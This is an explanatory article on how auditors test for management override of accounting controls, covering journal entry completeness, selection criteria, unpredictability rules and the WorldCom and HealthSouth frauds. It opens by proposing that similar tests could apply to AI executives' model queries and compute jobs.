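# Audit procedures against management override of controls, and their possible use on AI executives' model queries and compute jobs

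## What management override is and why every audit must test for it

Management override of controls happens when senior managers bypass the checks that apply to everyone else in a company, or order someone else to bypass them. Override is hard to see in large part because the checks may work well the rest of the time. Auditing standard-setters treat it as a risk in every company and require auditors to run three specific tests for it in every audit of a company's accounts, however honest the managers seem.

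The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies in the United States, sets out the tests in *AS 2401*. Many other countries adopt standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose counterpart to AS 2401 is *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), or ISA 240 (Revised).

Companies that develop AI have a similar problem. Their executives can query powerful models and start compute jobs (scheduled tasks, such as training runs, on the company's AI chips), and the staff who would check that use ultimately answer to the executives. Auditors have tested for management override for more than twenty years, and whether similar tests could help at AI companies depends on how the tests work in accounting.

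### The ledger, the accounts and the audit

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, chiefly a statement of profit and a balance sheet of what the company owns and owes. In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm gathers evidence about those statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, whether caused by error or fraud. The opinion carries "reasonable assurance", which the IAASB defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. Auditors do not decide whether anyone has broken the law, and a fraud that leaves the statements essentially correct is mostly outside their task.

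The figures in the statements come from the general ledger, the master record of the company's accounts, such as cash, sales, wages and debts to suppliers. The company records changes to the ledger as journal entries. Each entry has a debit side and a credit side, and the two must be equal.

Suppose a furniture maker buys $50,000 of timber on credit and uses it all within the year. The bookkeeper debits $50,000 to purchases, an expense account, and credits $50,000 to accounts payable, the account for money owed to suppliers. Costs and debts have both gone up, and the debits equal the credits.

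On the last day of the year, profit is disappointing, and the finance director tells the bookkeeper to make one more entry, debiting accounts payable $40,000 and crediting purchases $40,000. The debit reduces the recorded debt and the credit reduces the recorded expense, so the company appears to owe $40,000 less and to have earned $40,000 more. The ledger still balances, although no timber went back to the supplier and no money moved.

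*Fraud Detection in a GAAS Audit* (Ramos, 2004), a guide that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) published for its members, describes a real case involving the same two accounts, drawn from a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforcement release on the company Guilford Mills. The controller, who was the company's head of accounting, made false entries that debited accounts payable and credited purchases, which understated the debts and raised earnings significantly. Managers can also bypass the ledger and change the figures later, for instance while combining the accounts of several subsidiaries. Accountants call such a change a top-side adjustment.

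Some figures have no invoice behind them. If customers owe the furniture maker $600,000, somebody has to judge how much of that will never be paid, and this accounting estimate goes into the accounts as an expense. A manager who puts the bad debts at $30,000 when $60,000 would be more realistic has added $30,000 to profit without forging anything.

Materiality is the level at which a misstatement could influence the decisions of people who use the accounts. Ramos stresses that auditors have to consider trends, loan conditions and regulation as well as size. Suppose the furniture maker's true profit is $280,000 and its bank can call in a loan if profit falls below $300,000. A false entry that adds $20,000 to profit is only about 7% of the true figure, but it could still be material because it determines whether the bank can demand repayment.

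### Why controls bind staff better than managers

Internal controls are the rules, approvals and system checks that a company sets up to prevent or detect errors and misconduct. The IAASB divides anti-fraud controls into preventive controls, such as access restrictions and required authorisations, and detective controls, such as exception reports that list unusual transactions for review. Management is responsible for designing and running these controls, and also decides how much control to have and how much risk to accept.

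With decent controls, the furniture maker would have one clerk enter supplier invoices and another approve payments. Its software would refuse any journal entry above $10,000 unless a second person signed off. A clerk with something to hide would then need an accomplice or somebody's password. The finance director would need neither, because the director could raise the limit, act as the second signatory, or simply tell both clerks what to enter and offer a plausible reason. The weekly exception report would probably go to the director too.

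Managers can get around a control by manipulating the records themselves or by using their authority over the people who keep them. The PCAOB names both methods and says that management can direct employees to commit a fraud or ask for their help with it. Fraud by the managers of a single subsidiary may be enough to misstate the accounts of the whole group.

The second route matters because many controls split a task between two people and rely on the two not conspiring. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness' *Earnings Management and Fraud* (2000) points out that management can arrange any collusion a fraud needs and have someone prepare any false documents. The panel had been set up by the Public Oversight Board, which then oversaw the US auditing profession.

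In a small business, an owner who insists on approving everything may make up for otherwise weak controls and so reduce the risk of theft by employees. But the IAASB observes that domination by one person also makes override easier.

Auditors commonly test a sample of a company's controls and, where the controls work, check the figures in less detail. That reasoning fails when managers override controls. An auditor might pull two hundred payments, find a proper approval on every one and correctly conclude that the approval control works, even though a manager bypassed it for the one entry that matters. This is why the PCAOB describes override as the bypassing of controls that "otherwise may appear to be operating effectively". People who collude can also fake evidence that a control worked, and auditors rarely authenticate documents and aren't trained as experts in doing so. Auditors are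 more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by ordinary employees because, as the IAASB explains, managers can override the controls meant to stop similar frauds by others.

The requirement to test for override in every audit does not assume that managers are dishonest. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness thought that the vast majority prepare their accounts with a high level of integrity. It also thought that big frauds are seldom planned from the start and tend to grow from small steps by people who believe they are only exploiting an ambiguity in the accounting rules to reach a target. The PCAOB likewise says that enough pressure can lead otherwise honest people to commit fraud. If that is right, an auditor who correctly judges a finance director to be honest in March has only weak evidence of what the director will do in December when the company is about to breach a loan condition.

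### Three tests, whatever the auditor thinks of the risk

Auditors must test journal entries and other adjustments for any that are inappropriate or unauthorised. They must compare earlier accounting estimates with what happened, to see whether the errors tended to favour management. They must also examine the business purpose of any significant transaction that falls outside the company's normal course of business or looks unusual in its timing, size or nature.

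Auditors must test for management override in every audit, even if they believe the risk at a given client is close to zero. In most of a modern audit, they work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and concentrate their effort there. But under ISA 240 (Revised), auditors must treat override as a risk of material misstatement due to fraud (paragraph 40) and perform the tests (paragraph 47), in both cases "irrespective of the auditor's assessment of the risks of management override of controls". The PCAOB likewise says that auditors should perform the procedures because override can occur in unpredictable ways.

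Auditors still decide which entries to test, how many, and whether to look beyond the end of the year. Under AS 2401, they review the estimates where they see a risk of fraud, so that selection depends on their risk assessment. The tests are a minimum, and ISA 240 (Revised) requires auditors to consider whether a particular company calls for more.

The IAASB says it makes an exception for override because managers override controls in unpredictable ways and because the risk, though its level varies, is present in every entity. IAASB staff add in the *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) that override tends to affect many parts of the accounts at once, so the response has to cover all of them.

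Another reason, which seems at least as strong, is that an assessment of override risk would rest heavily on what managers tell the auditor and on records that managers control. A manager who is hiding something has a strong motive to appear low-risk. If auditors could skip the tests whenever they assessed the risk as low, the managers best at concealment would be the most likely to escape them. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness came close to this argument when it noted that concealment from the auditors is often a primary aim of a fraud, which can make the risk of fraud very difficult to assess.

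The earlier US standard, SAS 82, required auditors to assess the risk of fraud in every audit and gave them lists of warning signs, but let them decide how to respond. An auditor could note the signs and conclude that the work already planned was sufficient. According to Ramos, academic research on the standard found that auditors were good at spotting the signs but relatively poor at responding to them. The Public Oversight Board's analysis of SEC enforcement actions found management override in many of the fraudulent reporting schemes. The Panel on Audit Effectiveness (2000) accordingly recommended that auditors perform some "forensic-type" procedures on every audit.

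In its comments on the panel's draft, the Financial Executives Institute (2000), an association of corporate finance executives, strongly opposed mandatory forensic-type work. It argued that presuming the possibility of dishonesty would damage the trust between auditor and client and so slow the flow of information. It also argued that most companies would pay for work they did not need, and that the public would come to expect auditors to catch every fraud, which they cannot do. The institute conceded that the work could well uncover some frauds that a normal audit would miss, but it wanted such procedures only where the auditor's risk assessment called for them.

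Auditors would be examining entries made by the institute's members, but that doesn't make the members wrong about cost. At an honest company, the tests mostly confirm that nothing is amiss, and the company pays for them every year. The institute's proposed alternative is weaker, because it was more or less SAS 82. Testing every company can also protect trust, because under a risk-based rule, an auditor who starts pulling the finance director's journal entries suggests to the director that he or she is under suspicion.

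A later worry, and a harder one to answer, is that tests required on every audit become routine. In 2007 the PCAOB published a report on how auditors were handling fraud, based on recurring observations from its inspections of audit firms, with override among its topics (PCAOB, 2007). According to Hamilton (2007), in *PCAOB Details Auditor Duties Regarding Fraud Detection*, a number of auditors were taking a check-the-box approach, which the board thought unlikely to be very effective. The magazine CFO noted from the same report that some auditors had looked only superficially for overrides in journal entries. In October 2022, PCAOB inspectors were still finding problems such as insufficient testing of journal entries, according to the SEC's statement *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*.

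Routine does more harm here than in most kinds of checking, because the people being tested can learn it. A controller who has sat through ten audits knows roughly which entries the auditors will pull. Ramos says that successful fraudsters in general know the usual procedures and hide things where auditors are least likely to look. Paragraph 43 of ISA 240 (Revised) therefore requires auditors to build some unpredictability into the nature, timing and extent of their work on fraud risks. SAS 99, the US standard that followed SAS 82, had a similar rule. Such rules help if auditors take them seriously, but an auditor could presumably comply with them as a formality.

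Still, the inspection findings are evidence about how auditors carry out the tests, and they do not show that leaving the tests to judgment would work better. Ramos reports that even under SAS 82, which left the response to judgment, auditors usually reduced the list of warning signs to a checklist. The case for the unconditional rule is that it sets a minimum. What auditors do beyond that minimum depends on their attitude, which standard-setters have found hard to legislate.

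The PCAOB tells auditors to keep the possibility of fraud in mind regardless of their past experience with a company and their belief in its managers' honesty. The IAASB had a similar reminder in its older standard but removed it from the new one, although some commenters asked for it back. The IAASB thought the reminder might draw attention to the past, and that auditors should approach each engagement with "a fresh pair of eyes". It also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits clearly distinct from forensic ones. The three tests apply under both standards.

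### The standards in December 2026

The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board introduced the tests together into US auditing in 2002, in SAS 99. The standard took four years to develop and came out just after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the law that created the PCAOB. Ramos notes that auditors may have done some of this work before, but typically not in response to the risk of override.

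In April 2003 the new regulator, the PCAOB, adopted a set of the AICPA's standards on an interim basis, including SAS 99, which is now AS 2401, with amendments. AS 2401 still closely resembles the old standard. The features of suspicious journal entries that Ramos cites from paragraph 61 of SAS 99 are still in paragraph 61, and the questions to ask about unusual transactions are still in paragraph 67. But the PCAOB has moved much of the material on assessing risk into other standards and has expanded the part on unusual transactions.

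AS 2401 covers audits of public companies and of brokers and dealers registered with the SEC. The PCAOB has a revision on its agenda, but in November 2026 its staff were still evaluating feedback and developing a project plan, according to the board's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. The staff are to consider bringing the standard closer to ISA 240 (Revised) and the AICPA's new standard, and to examine how changes in technology affect it. The board has not issued a proposal, so the current standard still applies.

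Other US audits, including those of private companies, charities and governments, follow the AICPA's standards. In August 2026 its Auditing Standards Board approved SAS 151, which will replace its current fraud standard. The AICPA's *New Auditing Standard Clarifies and Enhances CPAs’ Responsibilities Relating to Fraud* (2026) explains that SAS 151 will apply to audits for periods ending on or after December 15, 2028, though firms may use it earlier. Among other changes, auditors will have to understand a company's whistleblower programme, if it has one, and how management handles allegations made through it.

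The international standard changes sooner. All 16 members of the IAASB voted for ISA 240 (Revised) in March 2025, and it applies to audits for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026. For companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audits under it will cover the 2027 accounts and will mostly finish in early 2028. Audits of 2026 accounts, now under way, still follow the older version, which already contains the three tests. The new American rules in SAS 151 would first apply to the same companies' 2028 accounts, a year later, because the AICPA sets its start date by when a period ends and the IAASB by when it begins.

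National adoption is also somewhat uneven. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB (2025), issued a matching standard in October 2025 with an equivalent start date. In Ireland the text was still a draft in June 2026, when the audit regulator, IAASA, published its *Exposure Draft* (2026).

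## Making sure the list of journal entries is complete

Suppose the furniture maker's auditors ask the finance director for the year's journal entries, and the director sends a spreadsheet with 8,000 rows. The auditors pick sixty entries, check the paperwork behind each and find nothing wrong. If the director deleted the false $40,000 entry before sending the file, the auditors would have missed it even if they had tested all 8,000 rows.

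Auditors select the entries they examine from a set of records called the population. The population is complete if it includes every record that belongs in it. Auditors do most of the work of checking this before they examine any entries.

### Getting the data

Auditors start by learning how entries get into the ledger. Under AS 2401 this may include who can initiate entries, what approvals they need, and whether staff record them directly online, with no physical evidence, or create them on paper and enter them in batches. ISA 240 (Revised) also covers how the company corrects entries. At the furniture maker, the auditors might learn that the payroll software posts a total every month, that two clerks post supplier invoices, and that the finance director has an administrator's login nobody had mentioned. They then know roughly what the list should contain, and if it has no payroll entries,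 or none under the director's login, they can ask why.

Next the auditors extract the data, ideally straight from the accounting system. Their own specialist runs the query or watches the company's IT staff run it. The query covers the whole year, with no filter on user, amount or type of entry. The PCAOB notes that electronic evidence often calls for an auditor with IT skills or a specialist.

Direct extraction gives the finance department fewer chances to edit the file, but it does little by itself to prove the list is complete. A query can have the wrong end date or skip a subsidiary, and someone with enough access can alter the database. Rows can also go missing when auditors load the file into their own software. The PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), a staff guide to testing journal entries, applies the completeness check to the imported data too.

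### Reconciling the list to the ledger

The main check is that, for every account, the opening balance plus all the listed entries equals the closing balance. The auditors take opening balances from last year's audited accounts and closing balances from the ledger.

Here are two of the furniture maker's accounts, with the $40,000 entry missing from the list:

| | Accounts payable (owed to suppliers) | Purchases (expense) |
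|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | $90,000 | $0 |
| Listed supplier invoices | +$700,000 | +$700,000 |
| Listed payments to suppliers | −$690,000 | n/a |
| Expected closing balance | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Closing balance in the ledger | $60,000 | $660,000 |
| Gap | −$40,000 | −$40,000 |

Purchases opens at zero because expense accounts are reset each year. The ledger balance of each account is $40,000 lower than the listed entries can explain, so the list is missing a debit to accounts payable and a credit to purchases. The auditors now know the accounts and the net amount, but not who posted the entry or why. The gap could also come from several smaller entries, and the omission may be innocent, for example if the export stopped on December 30.

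Adding up the list's debits and credits would not have revealed the deleted entry. Its debits and credits were equal, so the list still balances without it.

### What a clean reconciliation can miss

Suppose the director posted the false entry at the end of June, to satisfy the bank at the half-year, and reversed it in July. If both entries are missing from the list, the full-year reconciliation will still balance exactly because they cancel out. Reconciling month by month would show a difference in both June and July. It would still miss entries posted and reversed within the same month, but if the software numbers entries consecutively, a gap in the numbers may reveal that they are missing.

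Accountants at WorldCom, an American telecommunications company whose fraud came to light in 2002, posted pairs of entries like these. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), which presents the findings of a special committee of WorldCom's board, describes how staff moved negative balances out of certain asset accounts before the end of each of four successive quarters and moved them back the following month. One manager wrote in an email that they had not wanted to explain the negative balances to the outside auditor. If someone left both entries in such a pair off the list, an annual reconciliation would show no gap.

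Top-side adjustments are not entered in the ledger, so checking that the list of journal entries is complete won't reveal them. The director could leave purchases at $700,000 in the ledger and type $660,000 into the draft accounts. The list would be complete and would reconcile perfectly, but the published profit would still be $40,000 too high. AS 2401 gives consolidating adjustments, report combinations and reclassifications as examples of changes that generally don't appear as formal journal entries and may not be subject to the usual controls.

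Auditors therefore also trace each figure in the published statements back to the ledger balances behind it, and ask for the adjustment that explains each difference. In this example, someone would have to explain the $40,000 difference, and the adjustment would be added to the population for testing. This is laborious in a large group. Combining thirty subsidiaries produces many legitimate differences, because the group has to remove sales between its own companies, and a false adjustment can look much like the legitimate ones.

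Reconciliation can't reveal a transaction that nobody recorded. If the furniture maker throws a supplier's invoice in the bin, the list, the ledger and the statements will agree with one another even though all three are wrong. Auditors have to look for unrecorded transactions outside the company's books, for instance by asking suppliers what they are owed.

### The rules on completeness

Paragraph 49(b) of ISA 240 (Revised) explicitly requires auditors to gather evidence that the year's journal entries and "other adjustments" are complete. A ledger reconciliation alone would not satisfy this requirement, because it leaves out the other adjustments. The evidence must also cover the whole year, even if the auditor then tests only entries made at the end of the year.

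The PCAOB's requirement to test completeness comes from AS 1105.10, part of its general standard on audit evidence, rather than from the paragraphs on journal entries in AS 2401. According to PCAOB staff, auditors who use information produced by the company must test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them, and judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough. The staff apply this to the list of journal entries and name failure to test its completeness as a common deficiency among firms that audit smaller public companies.

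In practice, the two rules probably lead to much the same work. The American option of testing controls looks weak for this purpose, since these procedures exist because managers can get around controls. But the international rule doesn't specify a method either, so an auditor could presumably test controls under it too. The clearest advantage of stating the requirement expressly is that an auditor working through the fraud standard is less likely to miss it.

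### WorldCom

WorldCom paid other carriers to use their networks. These "line costs" were its largest expense, and accounting rules required it to deduct them from profit immediately. By early 2001 they were about 50% of revenue, but the company was reporting about 42%. From then until early 2002, the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, had accountants at headquarters capitalise $3.506 billion of line costs. They moved the costs into asset accounts, as if WorldCom had bought equipment and could spread its cost over many years.

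The amounts below are in millions of dollars and come from Beresford and colleagues and the SEC's 2002 amended complaint against WorldCom. The last column shows reported profit minus the capitalised costs, with no other corrections.

| Quarter | Line costs capitalised | Reported pre-tax profit | Profit without capitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | 544 | 988 | 444 |
| Q2 2001 | 560 | 159 | −401 |
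| Q3 2001 | 743 | 845 | 102 |
| Q4 2001 | 841 | 401 | −440 |
| Q1 2002 | 818 | 240 | −578 |

Published figures for the fraud vary. WorldCom's first announcement, in June 2002, put the improper transfers at $3.852 billion. The SEC's complaint lists $771 million for the first quarter of 2001 and $941 million for the fourth, because it includes $227 million and $100 million, respectively, that the accountants took from reserves. The committee's report gives two amounts for the third-quarter entry, $742,725,000 in one chapter and $797,725,000 in another; its quarterly table and the SEC both support the lower amount. Across the whole fraud, which began in 1999, the committee counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries.

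On April 20, 2001, six days before WorldCom announced its results, a manager in the general accounting department booked a $771 million reduction in line costs based on a single page of amounts and account numbers. WorldCom's staff called such entries "top-side" because headquarters made them after the quarter had ended, bypassing the business units. Unlike the top-side adjustments described above, these entries were in the general ledger, so a complete extract would have included them.

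WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, never got a complete list of journal entries. Beresford and colleagues found that the controller, David Myers, had refused Andersen's requests for access to the computerised ledger. In April 1999 Myers wrote that WorldCom had fought Andersen over access for the past two years. Andersen asked every quarter for a list of significant top-side entries, but its working papers contain no such list, and its lead partner later told Congress that the company had never supplied the entries. WorldCom's executives signed quarterly letters stating that they had made all financial records available. Andersen apparently did not tell the board's audit committee about the refusals.

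Even without the ledger, Andersen had two figures that did not match. The SEC's *In the Matter of Melvin Dick, CPA* (2008), an order that Andersen's lead partner settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes a test of additions to property and equipment. The auditors chose 23 projects from a population of $4.1 billion in open construction work. A schedule they already held put total additions for the first nine months of 2001 at $6.4 billion, including the false entries. They did not reconcile the two figures or notice that the test covered only part of the total. The test also stopped at September 30, and WorldCom capitalised another $841 million in the following quarter.

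WorldCom's staff had probably made that population less useful on purpose. In August 2001, Andersen sent WorldCom its planned procedures, which covered construction projects. Within about five weeks, WorldCom's accountants moved the first two quarters' capitalised costs out of the construction accounts. They moved the first batch mostly as ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. The committee thought the timing clearly suggested an attempt to avoid detection.

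The furniture maker's problem also occurred with WorldCom's line cost schedules, on a much larger scale. WorldCom left the false reductions off the schedules it gave Andersen, so their total was far higher than the line costs in the ledger and the published statements. According to the SEC, a reconciliation would have exposed the difference. Instead, the partner relied on management's word that there were no significant top-side entries.

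Andersen's staff refused to speak to the committee, which saw only some of the firm's documents, so Andersen's side is largely missing. The committee also could not interview Sullivan or Myers, but the mismatched totals don't depend on anyone's recollection.

WorldCom's internal auditors found the entries in 2002, even though they reported mostly to Sullivan and Myers had told the employee in charge of system security in July 2001 to keep them out of the area showing headquarters' adjustments. In May 2002 the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, brought forward a review of capital spending. Her team asked why the company's internal reports on that spending disagreed, and on May 29 a finance director told them that part of the difference was "prepaid capacity", a term they had apparently never heard. Sullivan asked them to postpone the review, but they continued. Gene Morse, a manager on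 the team, got into the computerised journal entry system and quickly found the first of the entries, which were very large and in round numbers.

On June 17 Cooper and a colleague took the question to the accountant who had posted an entry, then to the accountant's director, and then to Myers. Myers said he had no support for the entries and would not create any. WorldCom announced the misstatement on June 25, less than four weeks after the team first heard the term.

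An operations director, Robert Pierson, had found the same entries separately in May, after about ten minutes of searching the ledger. Andersen might have needed longer, because Pierson was already investigating a discrepancy in line costs and Morse knew to look for prepaid capacity. An auditor without such a lead would have faced a ledger in which, by the committee's account, hundreds of huge round-number entries had no proper support.

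## Selecting and examining journal entries

Once the auditors have a complete list, they have to choose which entries to examine. A large company may post 400,000 entries in a year, and the audit team may have time to trace only sixty of them to their paperwork.

Under AS 2401, auditors learn how the company makes its entries, select some for testing, decide how much of the year to cover, and question the staff who work on the accounts. If the company has good controls over journal entries and the auditors have tested those controls, they can examine fewer entries, but the PCAOB still expects them to select some and examine the support for each.

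### Asking the staff

Auditors have to ask people involved in financial reporting whether they know of anything inappropriate or unusual in the handling of journal entries. At the furniture maker, they would do best to speak to each clerk alone, before choosing any entries. They could ask whether anyone has told the clerk to post something the clerk didn't understand, or has reopened a month after the clerk closed it. If a clerk remembers the finance director posting an entry on New Year's Eve, the auditors can go straight to that entry instead of searching thousands of rows.

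These conversations take little effort, but if a clerk reports nothing, that is only weak evidence that nothing happened. The clerk may be keeping quiet out of fear or loyalty, or may not have seen what happened.

Auditors also have reason to ask about entries that someone tried and failed to post, which some accounting systems list in an exception report. If the furniture maker's software rejected a $40,000 entry on December 31 because it exceeded the $10,000 limit, then accepted it an hour later, someone either approved the entry or raised the limit.

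### The warning signs

Paragraph 61 of AS 2401 lists features that false entries often have. The reasons and innocent causes below are illustrations.

| Warning sign | Why it might indicate override | A common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The entry uses an unrelated, unusual or seldom-used account | Few people look at the account, so a false amount can sit there unnoticed | A one-off event, such as the sale of a building |
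| The person who made it doesn't normally make entries | A manager may post an entry personally because a clerk would ask questions | Somebody was covering for a colleague |
| Someone recorded it at the end of the period or after closing, with little or no explanation | By then managers know how far short the profit is, and a false entry has no true explanation | Accountants make many legitimate corrections at year-end, often in a hurry |
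| It has no account number, and someone made it before or during the preparation of the statements | The change may have gone straight into the draft statements, bypassing the ledger's controls | Somebody regrouped figures for presentation |
| The amount is a round number, or several amounts end in the same digits | Someone may have worked backwards from a profit target instead of forwards from an invoice | Estimates and rents are often round |

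Auditors also consider which account an entry affects. The PCAOB's examples include accounts that contain significant estimates, have a history of errors, or record transactions between companies in the same group. One-off entries, such as a write-down of a factory's value, deserve extra attention because they may not be subject to the controls on monthly sales and purchases.

Under AS 2401, auditors should ordinarily focus on the end of the reporting period, when false entries are often made, and consider whether to test the rest of the year. ISA 240 (Revised) is slightly stricter, requiring auditors to select some entries from the end of the period and determine whether the rest of the year needs testing. Managers of a company that reports quarterly face four deadlines a year, so testing only late December could miss most of a fraud.

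The list's obvious weakness is that it has been public since 2002. A finance director who has read it can post $39,740 instead of $40,000, use a clerk's login and type in a believable description.

### Random samples, filters and false alarms

Suppose 20 of the 400,000 entries are fraudulent and the auditors pick 60 at random. Each pick has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being fraudulent, so the chance of finding at least one fraudulent entry is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^60, or about 0.3%. The auditors would have to examine about 13,600 entries to have an even chance of finding one.

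Random sampling works well for finding common errors. If 5% of the entries were wrong, the same sample of sixty would find at least one error about 95% of the time. But it usually misses rare ones, and a manager who needs to move profit once a quarter may need only a few entries.

Auditors therefore filter the list first. They might keep only entries that someone typed in by hand during the last week of a quarter and that show one of the warning signs. If the filter flags 4,000 entries, including 10 of the 20 fraudulent ones, then one flagged entry in 400 is fraudulent, fifty times the rate in the whole ledger.

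The other 3,990 are false alarms. At half an hour each, examining all 4,000 would take 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A team without that much time might examine only entries with two or more warning signs. Suppose that leaves 200 entries, of which four are fraudulent. The table assumes auditors recognise every fraudulent entry they examine.

| Entries to choose from | Fraudulent entries among them | Number examined | Hours | Chance of finding at least one |
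|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 400,000 | 20 | 60, at random | 30 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 with one warning sign | 10 | 60, at random | 30 | 14% |
| 4,000 with one warning sign | 10 | All | 2,000 | 100% |
| 200 with two warning signs | 4 | 60, at random | 30 | 76% |
| 200 with two warning signs | 4 | All | 100 | 100% |

The narrower filter is still the better choice for a small team, even though it misses 16 of the 20 fraudulent entries, because finding one may be enough. An auditor who finds a false entry can search for others with the same login, account or description. But if the manager has avoided the warning signs every time, the filter will miss all the fraudulent entries, and examining the flagged entries more closely won't help.

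In January 2025, PCAOB staff wrote that they were still finding many deficiencies in journal entry testing. The law firm King & Spalding's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025) summarises the common ones. Some auditors set criteria for suspicious entries but tested none of the entries that met them. Others had no good evidence of why they had chosen their criteria.

### Following one entry to its documents

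Suppose the furniture maker's auditors have flagged the $40,000 entry. Someone posted it at 9:40 p.m. on December 31 under the finance director's login, with the description "Q4 adj." It reduces the debt to the timber supplier from $50,000 to $10,000. The director says the supplier overcharged and agreed to cancel most of the invoice, and gives the auditors a credit note for $40,000.

The explanation could be true, but it hardly helps the auditors tell an honest director from a dishonest one, since either would have offered an explanation. The credit note is only slightly better evidence, because it came from the person whose entry they are checking.

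The auditors start with the purchase order and the delivery record. The quantity delivered, multiplied by the agreed price, comes to $50,000, so there was no overcharge. Then they write to the supplier, at an address they found themselves, and ask what the furniture maker owed on December 31. The supplier replies that it was owed $50,000 and issued no credit note. Finally, they check the January bank statement, which shows a $50,000 payment to the supplier. This suggests that none of the debt had been cancelled, since companies don't usually pay cancelled debts.

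The auditors conclude that the entry has no genuine support and that the credit note is probably forged. If the supplier had confirmed the credit and the company had paid only $10,000, they would have noted the evidence and moved on, as happens in nearly all such checks.

Auditors' choice of evidence matters as much as the amount. Paragraph 42 of ISA 240 (Revised) requires them to design their work so that it isn't biased towards evidence that supports management's claims. The director supplied both the credit note and the entry, so matching them could hardly have contradicted the director, but the bank statement and the supplier's reply could have.

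The PCAOB warns that a third party involved in the fraud may send the auditor a false confirmation, and that several employees may give the same misleading explanation. If the timber supplier's owner were a friend of the director, the supplier's reply might have matched the credit note. The January payment would still have been hard to explain, which is a good reason to use more than one source.

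### HealthSouth: entries below the auditors' threshold

HealthSouth, an Alabama company, owned or operated about 1,800 healthcare facilities, including surgery centres and rehabilitation clinics. In its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Relief*, filed in March 2003, the SEC alleged that the company had overstated its earnings by at least $1.4 billion since 1999. For 2001, it had reported pre-tax income of $434 million when the true figure was about $9 million.

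According to the SEC, senior accounting staff met each quarter to close the gap between actual earnings and what Wall Street expected. In a second complaint, against five of the staff, the SEC wrote that they called the gap "the hole" and the false entries "dirt". They raised earnings mostly by reducing an account called "contractual adjustment", which estimated how much of each patient's bill insurers would not pay. To balance the books, they added fictitious assets at individual facilities, often labeled "AP Summary".

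The staff designed the entries to avoid detection by the auditors, Ernst & Young. They used the contractual adjustment account because its amounts were estimates, which left a limited paper trail. They routed each false increase through several intermediate entries and varied the amounts between facilities because identical additions would have looked suspicious. They knew that the auditors questioned additions to a facility's fixed assets only above a certain size, so they kept the false additions below that size.

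Both SEC complaints describe this threshold, but neither gives an amount. The $5,000 figure comes from an October 2003 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, where Michael Vines, who had worked in HealthSouth's fixed asset department until May 2002, testified that the auditors would not pay attention to items under $5,000. He said his supervisor had asked him to move expenses of between $500 and just under $5,000 into asset accounts. Those seem to have been real expenses recorded in the wrong accounts, whereas the SEC describes assets that staff had invented, so the $5,000 limit may not have applied to both in the same way.

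The auditors questioned at least one of the false additions. Vines testified that his supervisor looked for a real invoice of about the right amount, had him fetch a copy, scanned it into her computer and altered it for the auditors. The real asset was in Massachusetts, and the fake one was supposedly in Kansas. The SEC said that when the auditors asked for asset ledgers, staff replaced "AP Summary" with the names of specific assets that the facilities didn't have. An auditor who saw a plausible invoice and a matching ledger line therefore had two pieces of false evidence. Calling the vendor or visiting the clinic in Kansas would have been a much better test.

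Some employees had seen things the auditors could have asked about. Diana Henze, who ran the computer process that combined the company's accounts, testified that managers repeatedly had her reopen closed periods for more entries, and that earnings then jumped. She couldn't recall earnings ever going down. She complained to the compliance department in about November 1999. Its director, Kelly Cullison, ran the searches Henze suggested and found large entries, but had no access to the supporting documents. Cullison passed the complaint to her supervisor, who later told her the allegations were unsubstantiated. Henze considered going outside the company but chose internal channels. Vines didn't complain internally because he was afraid of losing his job. Neither went to Ernst & Young, though either might have answered if its auditors had asked directly.

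The SEC alleged that the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had told managers to "fix it" when earnings fell short. A federal jury acquitted Scrushy of all criminal charges in 2005 (Accounting Today, *SEC poised to file civil charges against Scrushy*). By the time of the House hearing, 15 other people had pleaded guilty, according to one of the congressmen. HealthSouth blamed Ernst & Young for missing the fraud, but the Alabama Supreme Court ruled against HealthSouth in that dispute (Alabama Public Radio, *Court Rules Against HealthSouth In Auditor Dispute*, 2014).

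### Why auditors have to be unpredictable

HealthSouth's staff could plan around the threshold because they knew what it was and could count on the auditors to keep using it. The unpredictability rule in paragraph 43 of ISA 240 (Revised) is aimed at this problem.

The IAASB's examples include testing accounts the auditors had judged immaterial, changing the sampling method, lowering the threshold for investigation and visiting a location unannounced. In the United States, the PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* gives similar examples, including selecting items outside the auditor's usual parameters.

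At HealthSouth, even a small random sample of entries below the threshold could have had a high chance of including a false one. The SEC says that the false amounts in one manager's accounts sometimes came close to $80 million a quarter. Splitting that into additions of less than $5,000 would have taken at least 16,000 entries, or about nine for every facility. If those were among 400,000 small entries, a random sample of sixty would have about a 91% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 0.3% in the earlier example.

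A few large false entries may then show up in a filter for size, and thousands of small ones may show up in a random sample. If the auditors examine only entries above a threshold that never changes, the small entries are completely safe. Even after selecting the false entries, the auditors would still have had to recognize that the invoices were forged, so an unannounced visit to check that the asset existed would also have been useful.

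The standard leaves the amount of unpredictability to the auditor's judgment. HealthSouth's staff would soon have adapted to a small change, such as lowering the threshold from $5,000 to $4,500.

### Automated detection

Auditors have used statistics to examine journal entries for years. In 2010, Debreceny and Gray tested the digits in journal entries against Benford's law, the observation that in many sets of figures about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented figures often don't fit this pattern. More recent systems model the normal entries in a given ledger and rank the rest by how unusual they are.

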